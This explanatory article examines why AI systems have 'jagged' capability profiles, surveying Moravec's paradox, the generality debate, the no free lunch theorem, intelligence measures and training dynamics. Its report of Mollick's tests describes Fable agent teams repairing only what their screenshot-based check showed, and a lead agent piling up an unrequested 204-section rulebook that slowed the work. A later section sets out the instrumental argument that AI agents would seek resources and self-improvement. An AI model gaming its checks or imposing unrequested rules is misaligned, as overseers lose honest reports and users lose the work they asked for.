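# Jagged capabilities: why general learning systems are good at some skills and poor at others

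## What is a jagged capability profile?

A capability profile is how well a system performs on each of a chosen set of tasks or abilities. The profile is jagged when its strengths and weaknesses differ markedly from the human pattern. People mostly use "jagged" to describe large language models, the artificial intelligence (AI) systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In the summer of 2025, AI systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. A few months later Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several leading chatbots that his car had to go to a repair shop 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. They recommended walking, which hardly anyone who can solve olympiad problems would suggest. Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’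 can reframe the AI debate*, reports both episodes.

### What a system could learn and what it has learned

A chess program's capability profile is easy to explain, because its programmers built it only to play chess. A language model's profile is harder to explain. The model is a general learner, meaning a system whose learning method can acquire skills in many unrelated domains, given data, time and computing power. The same method learns French, tax law and Python programming, so one might expect the model to be about equally good at all three.

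That expectation confuses what a system could learn with its competence, which is what it can do now. A newborn child can learn any human language, but by the age of ten speaks only the one or two that family and neighbours speak. The child's capacity for language isn't narrow, but a child who hasn't learned Finnish can't interpret from it.

A general learner's skills depend heavily on its training objective and its training distribution. The training objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers, such as reward or prediction error. The training distribution is the range of examples or situations in training, weighted by how often each occurs. The weighting matters as much as the range. If a collection of texts holds a million computer programs and three letters of condolence, a system that learns from it will get very little practice with such letters.

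### The two stages of training

Pretraining comes first and gives a language model most of its breadth. In this stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text. *Jagged Intelligence*, Mitchell's article in The Yale Review, describes a single step. The model receives a passage with the last word missing and assigns each word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", words such as "deserved" and "expected" should get a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. A separate program then adjusts the model's parameters, the strengths of the connections inside it, to give the actual next word a higher probability. Developers repeat this over web pages, books, video transcripts and any other text they can get, until the model can write fluent prose on almost any subject. Because the training objective is prediction error,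 the model picks up whatever skills lower that error on text people happened to write down, rather than skills from a list drawn up in advance.

Developers then train the model further, partly on the preferences of human raters and partly by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the second method, the model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes the kind of steps that led to a correct answer more likely. Metz explains that this suits mathematics and code because an answer is right or wrong and software passes or fails its tests. No program can grade a short story or a philosophical essay that way. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, observed that models trained this way begin on their own to break problems into intermediate steps and try several strategies (quoted in Willison, 2025). Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review* dates the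 first demonstration of the method to OpenAI's o1 model of late 2024. He credits the method with most of the progress of 2025, when models stayed about the same size while laboratories moved computing power from pretraining to much longer runs of reinforcement learning.

### Where the word comes from

The observation is much older than the term "jagged". In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) gives two examples. People find it hard to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads but easy to draw a box around each cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but did not match people at drawing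 the boxes until the 2010s.

Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has had a very long time to refine seeing and moving, so people do both without effort and mostly without awareness. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people are not very good at it. How hard a task feels therefore reflects how well evolution has equipped people for it, and may have little to do with how hard it is to build a machine that does it.

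Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, objects that nobody has ever tested the paradox, and that it describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on but doesn't predict which will prove hard. This objection seems right, though incomplete. Tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or out of reach for both, attract little research and so are left out of the comparison. Erdil's two examples still hold, but a few striking reversals can't show how common reversals are. Moravec's observation also differs from the one discussed here. He was comparing programs that different people had written for different jobs, so a checkers program, for example, never had the chance to learn about cats. The puzzle about language models concerns strengths and weaknesses within a single system.

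The term "jagged" came into use in September 2023, when Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and seven colleagues released *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a working paper on an experiment with management consultants. Toner explains the image in an October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. If tasks that seem about equally difficult to people are placed along a line, the edge of what AI can do weaves back and forth across it, so some of the tasks are well within AI's reach, some are borderline and some are beyond it. A worker who decides which tasks to give AI by how hard they look will therefore give it some that it can't do.

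Karpathy's *Jagged Intelligence* (July 2024) applied the word "jagged" to AI systems themselves rather than to the frontier of their capabilities. In its examples, leading models could solve complex mathematical problems but gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. ChatGPT-4o counted only two of the three r's in "barrier". Models that could identify thousands of kinds of dogs or flowers could not tell whether two circles overlapped. In people, Karpathy wrote, knowledge and problem-solving abilities are highly correlated and grow together from birth to adulthood. Karpathy did not think the models' faults were fundamental. He considered the biggest to be a lack of "cognitive self-knowledge", roughly a model's grasp of what it does and does not know.

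Mollick replied within three minutes with a link to the 2023 paper, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it. O'Toole (2026) describes the exchange in *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, and concludes that the paper probably inspired the phrase. Metz credits only Karpathy with the phrase.

### The pattern in late 2026

Most of those examples are now out of date, and the strengths have grown enormously. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Alpöge found the proof working with Claude, Anthropic's language model. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*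 that the proof was written in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical arguments precisely enough that a computer can check them. It was 17 million lines long, which is likely more Lean code than people have ever written.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checking programs accepted the argument. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a further check of all 175,187 files, which also found no errors. The proof is in a form that is far easier for a program to check than for a person to read. Rubinstein's guide for mathematicians, written with the help of three AI systems, was 265 pages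 long by 22 November and still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove.

Eleven days before the proof appeared, Mollick (2026) published *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, an assessment of Claude Fable 5.2, a new Anthropic model he had used before its release. He takes artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean matching most human experts at most intellectual work that can be done on a computer, and judges the model "almost" there. Mollick asked it to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console, for which there seem to be no public instructions. Fable read the code of the two applications that control the keyboard and wrote six working games at the first attempt. Asked to start a business, it screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sales reps about park and water projects before they went out to bid. It drew the first issues from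 the public agendas of 201 city and county governments. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students.

The weaknesses that remain lie in taste and judgment. In Mollick's words, they are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations" (confident statements that the model has made up). Mollick asked Fable to recreate a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and to make it fun. The first version was a fifteen-week course website with tests, accurate but joyless. The second included a childish game about ringing bells. The site's explanations of the poems' rhythm and wording were confident but ignored what Auden had said about the work. Mollick and other AI systems checked the site and found no major factual errors. Fable had noticed none of the other faults, though each took only minutes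 to fix once Mollick pointed it out.

A larger project went wrong in a similar way. 新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese report on Mollick's tests, describes how teams of Fable agents built 328 three-dimensional virtual worlds in two days. The quality varied and some ideas recurred, such as a cyclone of animals that three teams each made. Mollick told the agents to stop building and polish what they had. They decided that each new version had to beat the old one on twelve test screenshots, as judged by a panel of AIs, and the teams soon began repairing only what those screenshots showed. The lead agent banned this and wrote stricter rules. By the next morning there was a rulebook of 84 sections, which Mollick had not requested. Twelve days later it had 204 sections and about 87,500 words, and approving a single world took most of a day. A research paper similarly grew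 to 182 pages, because Fable answered every criticism with more analysis and never cut anything.

This is one expert user's account of self-chosen tasks, with no scores and no human teams doing the same work for comparison. Mollick admits that the instruction to polish was vague, and cannot always tell a weakness in the model from unclear instructions. Still, the same thing happened in test after test. Fable assigned critics and fact-checkers to nearly every project, and they found and fixed local faults, but none of them checked whether the whole work had become too long or too dull. In an April 2025 post that Willison quotes, Mollick had already called two earlier models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, a form of "Jagged AGI". The complaint then was that users needed human expertise to find out where the models worked at all.

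### Uneven, erratic or simply weak

Writers often use "jagged" for different kinds of faults that need different remedies. Strictly, jaggedness is unevenness between domains. A model that is superb at proving theorems but poor at judging when a project is finished has a jagged profile, even if it behaves the same way every time.

Erratic performance is variation within a single domain, between questions that a person would regard as the same. Mitchell cites research at Apple that tested older models by adding irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, because the smaller ones still count. Every model tested did substantially worse on problems with such additions than on the originals. Mitchell treats this brittleness as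 an illustration of jaggedness, and the two often occur together. But a user who knows that a model is bad at spatial puzzles can avoid using it for them, while avoiding certain subjects doesn't help if the model solves a problem in one wording and fails it in another.

A model that answers inconsistently can also appear to have uneven capabilities. Mollick's *On Jagged AGI* (2025) points out that test scores can change dramatically with the phrasing of the questions. If a test phrases each question only one way, a low score in a domain may reflect an unlucky choice of words rather than a real weakness. Testers can tell the two apart by asking each question in several ways.

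Jaggedness is also different from low overall ability. A system that performs every task at the level of a struggling ten-year-old is weak, but it may not be jagged. Improving at everything doesn't necessarily make a system less jagged, since the gaps between its best and worst skills can stay the same, or widen if the best skills improve fastest.

### Why people are the yardstick

People are better at some tasks than others, and even the average scores of a whole population vary from task to task. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) therefore measure jaggedness against a human baseline, and they call the concept "inherently anthropocentric". A machine that easily drew boxes around cats in images but struggled with ten-digit multiplication would have very uneven raw scores, but on their account it would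 count as smooth because people show the same pattern. A system that was worse than people by the same margin on every task, or better by the same margin, would also count as smooth. They also give a formula for how far a system departs from the human pattern.

The baseline can be a sample of ordinary adults or a sample of experts, and the choice can reverse a finding. If a model drafts contracts better than most adults but worse than most lawyers, drafting counts as a strength against the first baseline and a weakness against the second. The profile also depends on how finely the tasks are divided. Psychologists' schemes of human mental ability have some ten to twenty broad categories, while a European catalogue of occupational skills has around 14,000 entries. Too few categories can hide a severe weakness inside a good average, but a profile with thousands is too long for anyone to take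 in. A claim that a model is jagged is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the comparison group and the tasks.

Mollick's rulebook is hard to classify this way. 新智元 reports that Mollick had seen the same habits in plenty of good organisations, and that he remarked that if creating a bureaucracy rules out general intelligence, many people fail the test too. A failing that human teams share to the same degree does not depart from the human pattern. Fable's failure to notice the problem is a better candidate for a departure, because Mollick considers knowing when your own work is not yet good enough a large part of being an expert. It also resembles the lack of self-knowledge that Karpathy complained of in 2024. Whether it is a real gap depends on how often human experts, given the same vague instruction and a thousand colleagues, would have asked whether the rulebook was a mistake.

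## Does being able to learn any skill mean being good at every skill?

A system that could learn any computable skill (one that some computer program could carry out) with unlimited data, time and memory may still have few skills now and learn new ones slowly. People may call such a system "general", but they may also use the word for a system that is competent at everything after a finite amount of training, or for one that picks up new skills quickly.

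A very simple program could store every question in its training examples with the right answer, and guess at random when it meets a new question. With enough memory and examples, it can learn any skill that consists of giving fixed answers to a finite list of questions. Yet it is bad at nearly everything and learns about as slowly as a learner can. In multiplying three-digit numbers, for example, there are 900 numbers and therefore 810,000 ordered pairs. After 1,000 different examples, the program gets those 1,000 products right and almost everything else wrong, a score of about 0.1%. It becomes perfect only when it has seen all 810,000 pairs.

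Being a fast learner doesn't mean being good at many skills either. A linguist who can pick up a language in six months still can't speak languages she has never studied.

### LeCun, Hassabis and the chess champion

In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly about whether general intelligence exists. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that the concept was "complete BS". Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes both positions.

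LeCun thinks human intelligence is highly specialised and only looks general to humans themselves. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) quotes his reasoning that people are general across the problems they can imagine, but cannot imagine many others. LeCun gave chess as an example of a human weakness, because playing it well means searching a huge tree of possible moves and people have too little memory to do that.

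Hassabis answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any practical, finite system has to specialise to some degree around the target distribution, the range of tasks it is learning to handle. But he claimed that the underlying design of a general system lets it, in "the Turing Machine sense", learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and Hassabis regards human brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

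So Hassabis's remark about Turing machines defended the claim about unlimited resources, which concerns what AI systems could learn rather than how competent they are. That is why he could say at Davos a month later, as Fortune (2026) reports, that the AI systems of the day were "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence.

In February 2026, LeCun and three co-authors set out his side of the argument more fully in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They start from the premise that human intelligence is not general, and they consider two reasons for thinking that it is. The first is that an average educated person can do a wide variety of things, such as planning, moving about and reasoning abstractly. They reply that the same person can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. The second is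 that people can learn to specialise in whatever they choose. They answer with the example of Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time. He shows how far human learning can go in chess, but it is now fairly easy to write a program that plays much better, so they conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. Many animals also do things that people can't do well, such as finding their way by echo.

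The Carlsen example shows that human learning has a ceiling, and a low one on some tasks, but not that human learning is narrow. Someone who could become a competent lawyer, plumber or chess player has broad abilities even if a machine would do better at all three. Fast Company notes that many researchers make this reply to LeCun and point out how general people are compared with a calculator. People can also write a chess program easily, which is further evidence of their broad abilities. Carlsen plays far better chess with a laptop than without one, so any judgment of a learner's abilities depends partly on whether the learner may use tools.

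The paper's next premise is that real learners have limited resources. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that brains are even approximately Turing machines, but argue that even if they were, people's finite memory, time and attention would limit them to a tiny fraction of all possible problems. For example, ten yes-or-no facts can be combined in 1,024 ways, so there are 2^1024 possible rules for giving a yes-or-no answer based on those facts, a number with 309 digits. But nearly all of these rules are arbitrary lists of answers that nobody would want to learn, so a learner could be unable to learn almost every possible rule and still be able to learn nearly every useful one.

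The same point has also been made in terms of energy. If a system spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, the share for each task approaches zero. This holds only if the shares are equal. A learner could spend half its energy on the most useful task, a quarter on the next, an eighth on the next, and so on. Every task would then get some energy, though most would get too little to matter. The argument also assumes that work on one task doesn't help with the others, which is an empirical question about transfer.

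From these premises they criticise most definitions of AGI. They sort the definitions by whether a system must be able to learn tasks or do them straight away, and by which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything people can do, or anything important that people can do. They argue that a definition requiring a system to do everything computable isn't feasible, that one based on human abilities isn't really about generality, and that one with no clear test can't guide research. They propose aiming instead for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", meaning a system that can learn to beat people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure such a system by how fast it learns. This is an odd goal for a paper that favours specialisation, because it demands more breadth than several of the definitions it would replace. They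 also don't say what makes a task useful.

Neither side expects a finite system to be equally good at everything, and both agree that people can learn an enormous range of things. They disagree partly about whether "general" should describe a learner with ideal resources or one with real resources, but the substantive disagreement is about engineering. Goldfeder and colleagues think that the AI that folds proteins shouldn't be the one that folds laundry, and cite AlphaFold, a DeepMind system built specifically to predict the structure of proteins. They allow that a single system might keep up with specialised ones if it divided itself internally into specialised parts. This concession weakens their case considerably, because to its user such a system would still be one system with many skills.

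### The no free lunch theorem

Both sides accept the no free lunch theorem, which people often take as proof that no system can be good at everything. David Wolpert published the version for learning from examples in 1996. Roughly, if every possible problem is equally likely, all learning methods are equally accurate on cases they have not seen. In 1997, Wolpert and William Macready published a version for search, the task of finding the best option among many.

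*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the theorem with an example about breakfast. Every morning you get a bowl of oatmeal that is either tasty (T) or not (N), and you try to predict which from the previous mornings. Over three mornings there are eight possible sequences. Suppose the first two bowls were tasty. Only TTT and TTN remain, so "tasty" and "not tasty" are each the right guess in one of the two cases. The same holds whatever the earlier bowls were. The table compares a sensible-looking rule, "same as yesterday", with its opposite.

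| First two mornings | "Same as yesterday" guesses | "Opposite of yesterday" guesses | Right if the third is T | Right if the third is N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T, T | T | N | Same | Opposite |
| T, N | N | T | Opposite | Same |
| N, T | T | N | Same | Opposite |
| N, N | N | T | Opposite | Same |

Each rule is right in four of the eight cases. If you also have to predict the first and second mornings, there are 128 possible methods. Each method makes no errors in one sequence, one error in three sequences, two errors in another three, and three errors in the remaining one. Averaged over all eight sequences, every method is wrong half the time.

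More data does not help. Suppose bowls differ in temperature, colour and smell, each with two values, so there are eight kinds. You taste six kinds and dislike them all. The other two could both be good, both be bad, or only the first or only the second could be good. If these four outcomes are equally likely, each untasted kind still has an even chance of being good.

The theorem therefore depends on the assumption that all problems are equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain that critics have long objected that this amounts to assuming learning is impossible. If the past carries no information about the future, no method of learning from the past beats any other. For search, Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that when every problem in a set is equally likely, all methods perform equally exactly when the set includes, for each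 problem, every version with the values shuffled among the options. Someone looking for the lowest point in a landscape would have to consider any jumble of the same heights as likely as a smooth valley. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the problems people face in practice are unlikely to meet this condition.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that data from real problems has low Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of data is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A random string almost always has high complexity. The chance that any program at least 20 bits shorter than the string can produce it is less than one in 500,000. Nearly all possible datasets also have high complexity, but real ones compress well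 because they contain patterns.

Neural networks also favour simple patterns, even in domains they weren't designed for. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and turned each row into an image, with one pixel for each column. A small network designed to recognise images learned to classify the rows well, though neighbouring pixels had nothing to do with each other. In another experiment, OpenAI's GPT-3 language model gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas. GPT-2, an earlier model, favoured simple, repetitive sequences even before training, when its settings were random. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a single learner can do well in many domains, and that the theorem "should play no part" in debates about how to build models.

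In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) denies that the theorems imply that we should treat all problems as equally likely. He argues that a method performs well to the extent that it fits the problems it is used on, and that knowing real problems aren't all equally likely doesn't tell anyone which method fits them. One of his examples is cross-validation, in which a researcher tries several methods on data held back from training and picks the one that performs best. Averaged over all possible problems, picking the worst would work just as well. No scientist would pick the worst, so scientists must be assuming something about the world, and Wolpert argues that nobody has stated that assumption precisely.

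A more modest claim still holds without assuming that all problems are equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald write that for any fixed rule that goes from data to conclusions, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other rule does well. Every such learner therefore needs an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some patterns over others that fit the data equally well. Legg and Hutter (2007) give an example in *Universal Intelligence*. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but only a preference for simplicity favours that answer, because the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its next value is 58.

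The theorem therefore does little to explain jagged profiles. It guarantees that every learner is weak at some possible problems, but these may all be patternless problems that nobody will ever set. It gives no reason to think that a model must get worse at poetry as it gets better at mathematics. It also compares methods given the same data, whereas a model may be weak at a skill simply because it has had little practice.

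A preference for simplicity doesn't make a learner good at every simple task either. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, do a limited amount of computation for each input. Goldblum and colleagues note that this prevents them from carrying out many short algorithms that would generalise well. Even a transformer that writes out its reasoning step by step is not a full Turing machine, because it can take in only a finite amount of text. Physical brains and computers are finite too, which is presumably why Hassabis wrote "approximate".

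### Performance or speed of learning

Two well-known definitions of machine intelligence, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter and by François Chollet, try to make general ability precise. Legg and Hutter imagine an agent that acts in an environment, observes what happens and receives rewards. They define the agent's universal intelligence as a weighted total of how well it does in every computable environment:

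Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which is never more than 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of its shortest description. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. The definition avoids the no free lunch theorem by giving simple environments more weight than complicated ones.

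Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played world-class chess, scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure because it can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complicated environment. They rank it below a crude program that records which actions have paid off in the past, because that program can exploit some regularities in almost any environment. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run. It weighs every computable environment it might be in and always chooses the action with the best expected future. Legg and Hutter were unsure how well people would score. Much of the human brain deals with information from the human senses, and they suggested that a person might not score much higher than some machine-learning programs.

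*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to the measure because it rejects the use of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, to justify the weights. Another objection is that Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed exactly, so building a practical test on the definition is not straightforward, as Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

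The main problem with using universal intelligence to understand jagged systems is that it is a single number. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) point out that two systems can have the same average score when one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They propose to measure how widely a system's successes are spread over levels of difficulty, and to call it more general when the spread is small. Their formula would rate a system as less general if it succeeded on some very easy tasks, some very hard ones and few in between. But the formula can't replace a measure of how much a system can do, because it measures only how far the successes lie from their average difficulty. A system that passes only tasks of difficulty 90 to 100 gets the same score as one that passes only tasks of difficulty 0 to 10, and a system that solves everything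 up to difficulty 100 gets a lower score than either.

Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed in 2019 defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. The definition takes account of the range of tasks, the system's built-in knowledge, how much experience it gets and how hard it is to generalise from that experience. Suppose two programs become equally good at chess, one after a thousand games and the other after a hundred million. If they started with the same built-in knowledge, the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

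Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence counts reward from the start, so an agent that is slow to work out what to do scores lower. This makes it only partly fair for Goldfeder and colleagues, whose own measure is close to Chollet's, to criticize Legg and Hutter for valuing ability over adaptability. Legg and Hutter's measure differs more clearly from Chollet's in how it treats built-in knowledge. If engineers gave an agent the right behaviour for a million simple environments in advance, it would get full credit for that behaviour under Legg and Hutter's formula but very little under Chollet's.

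An agent can score high on either measure and still have a jagged profile. It can have high universal intelligence and be useless in many complicated environments, because the measure gives those environments very little weight. An efficient learner may be poor at a subject because it hasn't studied it. A system can also be very good at some skills and poor at acquiring new ones. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said in 2026 that current models were strong at code and mathematics but still could not learn from experience, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*.

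### A learner that chooses what to study

The learners discussed so far learn from whatever examples or rewards someone provides. A system that chose what to learn could look for weaknesses that got in the way of its goals and work on them. Its abilities might then be much less uneven, because some skills help with almost any goal.

The idea comes from an argument about AI motives that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made in 2008. He argued that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and self-improvement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in a 2012 paper and in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). An agent trying to cure a disease and one trying to win chess tournaments would both benefit from more computing power and better thinking. The argument extends naturally to skills. Planning, programming,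 persuasion and judging probabilities are useful for nearly any large project, so a capable learner that could study them would have good reason to.

How many gaps this would fill depends on the learner's goal. For example, a learner trying to make money from the newsletter for sales reps that Claude Fable 5.2 proposed to Mollick would have reason to practise clear writing, bookkeeping, selling, and the programming needed to collect public agendas. It would have no use for poetic metre or for most of the 14,000 or so entries in the European catalogue of occupational skills. A learner with a more ambitious goal, such as running a national economy, would need far more of them.

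Even a useful skill may not be worth learning. A visitor who spends a week in Helsinki would benefit from speaking Finnish, but using a translation app takes much less effort than learning the language. Bostrom recognised this exception: an agent that can get reliable expert advice may have little need for knowledge of its own. AI systems can often call on other programs, so a learner with a calculator has little reason to practise long multiplication. Such a learner might have many gaps in its own skills but few when it can use its tools. Its study time is also limited, so learning one skill leaves less time for others.

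A learner also has to know that it has a weakness. In Mollick's tests, Fable did not notice when its own projects became too long or too dull. Letting it choose its own lessons wouldn't have helped much, because it would have seen no reason to study concision. Other skills are hard to practise even when a learner knows it needs them. Judging which research programmes will succeed is very useful for many goals, but a learner may have to wait ten years to find out whether a judgment was right.

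The instrumental argument is good evidence that a capable learner that can choose what to study would not stay bad at programming or planning for long. It is much weaker evidence about skills that matter to people but not to the learner's own goals. Such a system could run a profitable company and still be terrible at writing jokes if humor didn't help the business.

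## How does a training objective decide what gets learned?

For most AI systems, developers choose a training objective and the data. Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, then adjusts the network to lower its loss. The loss is a number, such as the average prediction error, that measures how badly the network performs on the objective.

Each step of gradient descent starts with a small batch of examples. The network produces an output for each one, and a program computes the loss. For every parameter, the program then works out how much the loss would change if that parameter alone increased slightly. These slopes together make up the gradient. The program moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with new batches many thousands of times.

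None of these steps refers to a skill. A skill improves only if the changes that lower the loss also happen to improve it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, make this precise with a simplified network whose loss is a weighted sum over separate skills:

L = Σ pᵢ × ℓ(sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the network's level at skill i, ℓ(sᵢ) is the loss from its mistakes at that level, and pᵢ is how often the skill comes up in training. The push that a training step gives to skill i is pᵢ times the slope of ℓ. Developers can also multiply the push by making some mistakes count more. A skill that comes up in 1% of examples but counts ten times as much gets the same push as one that comes up in 10%. A skill that never affects the loss gets no push, even if people care about it a lot.

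How well a network learns a skill also depends on how hard the skill is to learn and how much it shares with other skills the network is learning.

### An illustration with three skills

As an invented example, suppose a system can learn programming, translation and logic puzzles, all equally easy to learn, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the objective. Competence at each skill is 1 − e^(−x), where x is the training effort the skill receives, so competence starts at 0, rises quickly and then levels off just below 1. The system's score is the weighted sum of the three competences, and training has 2 units of effort to divide among the skills.

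Extra effort on a skill raises the score at a rate equal to the skill's weight times e^(−x). The rates start at 0.6 for programming, 0.3 for translation and 0.1 for logic puzzles, so all the effort should go to programming until its rate falls to 0.3, which takes about 0.69 units. Programming and translation then split the rest equally, ending with about 1.35 and 0.65 units, and both their rates fall to 0.16. The rate for logic puzzles is still 0.1, so moving any effort to them would lower the score.

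| Situation | Programming | Translation | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort 2, best split | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Effort 4, best split | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| Effort 2, same split, but half the effort on programming also counts for logic puzzles | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Effort 2, best split, but translation takes four times as much effort | 0.85 | 0 | 0.10 |

The best split scores 0.59, whereas dividing the effort equally would give a competence of 0.49 at everything and a score of 0.49. The system that does best by its objective therefore can't do logic puzzles, which get no effort until the total effort passes about 2.9 units. With 4 units the gap narrows, but programming is still far ahead.

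If practicing programming also helps with logic puzzles, the system becomes slightly better at puzzles than at translation, even though it spent no effort on puzzles directly. Difficulty matters just as much. If translation takes four times as much effort, the system spends none on it and puts the little effort left over from programming into puzzles, even though puzzles have a third of translation's weight.

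Language models can learn almost nothing from a sizeable part of their training data, as Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. One might expect slow improvement instead, since gradient descent still gives a low-weight skill a weak push. The researchers made up biographies of 320,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and mixed them into ordinary web text. Models with 70 million parameters remembered almost none of these facts when the biographies made up a quarter of the text or less, and began to learn them only when the share passed about 30%. Training for longer barely helped. At a share of 20%, accuracy stayed near zero even after a model had trained on each biography about 3,000 times.

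Gu and colleagues explain this by the model's limited capacity to store information. Training uses that capacity where it lowers the loss most, and below the threshold that is always the web text. Larger models have room for both the web text and the biographies, so their thresholds are lower. If this explanation is right, a model could learn more biographies from a smaller collection, because each person would come up more often. Models did learn more biographies when Gu and colleagues removed some from the collection. They also found a threshold for a simple mathematical skill, calculating the slope of a line between two points.

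### Shu and Wei's theory of uneven training

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, turn the idea of a limited training budget into a general theory of jaggedness. They treat each capability as a function Cᵢ of the network's parameters, with higher values for better performance. A training step changes it by roughly

ΔCᵢ ≈ −η⟨∇Cᵢ, g⟩

where g is the gradient of the loss, η is the step size, and ∇Cᵢ is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to improve the capability fastest. The angle brackets measure how far the two directions agree. If moving down the loss also moves up the capability, the capability grows. If the two directions are at right angles, it stays as it was.

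A capability's share of the "optimization energy", Eᵢ, is the size of this change for that capability divided by the total for all capabilities. Jaggedness, J, is the variance across capabilities of their gains over all of training. Unlike the measure that Morris and colleagues use, J has no human baseline. It also measures gains rather than levels, so a network that started out uneven and improved equally at everything would have a J of zero.

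For the finite-budget theorem, they define the training budget B as the total length of all the steps, and divide each step among the capabilities according to their shares. Capability i gets Wᵢ in total, and all the Wᵢ add up to B. Leaving out errors that are small when the steps are small, the theorem states that

- the gains of all capabilities together are at most β × B, and
- the gain of each capability is at least α × Wᵢ,

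where α and β are the lowest and highest rates at which steps turn into capability. If one capability takes more of a fixed budget, the guaranteed minimum for the others falls.

But their actual gains needn't fall. Suppose α is 0.5 and β is 2. A capability with 4 units of budget is sure to gain at least 2. With only 2 units, it is sure to gain only 1, but it could gain 4 in a run where every step is highly effective. The theorem implies a trade-off in actual gains only if all steps are about equally effective.

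A companion theorem, that concentrated budgets produce jagged gains, has the same weakness. Suppose programming gets one unit of budget early in training, when each unit produces a gain of 2, and translation later gets four units, when each produces a gain of 0.5. Both skills gain 2, so J is zero, although translation had four-fifths of the budget. The proof works if gains are proportional to budgets, but the stated assumptions also allow cases like this one, where they aren't.

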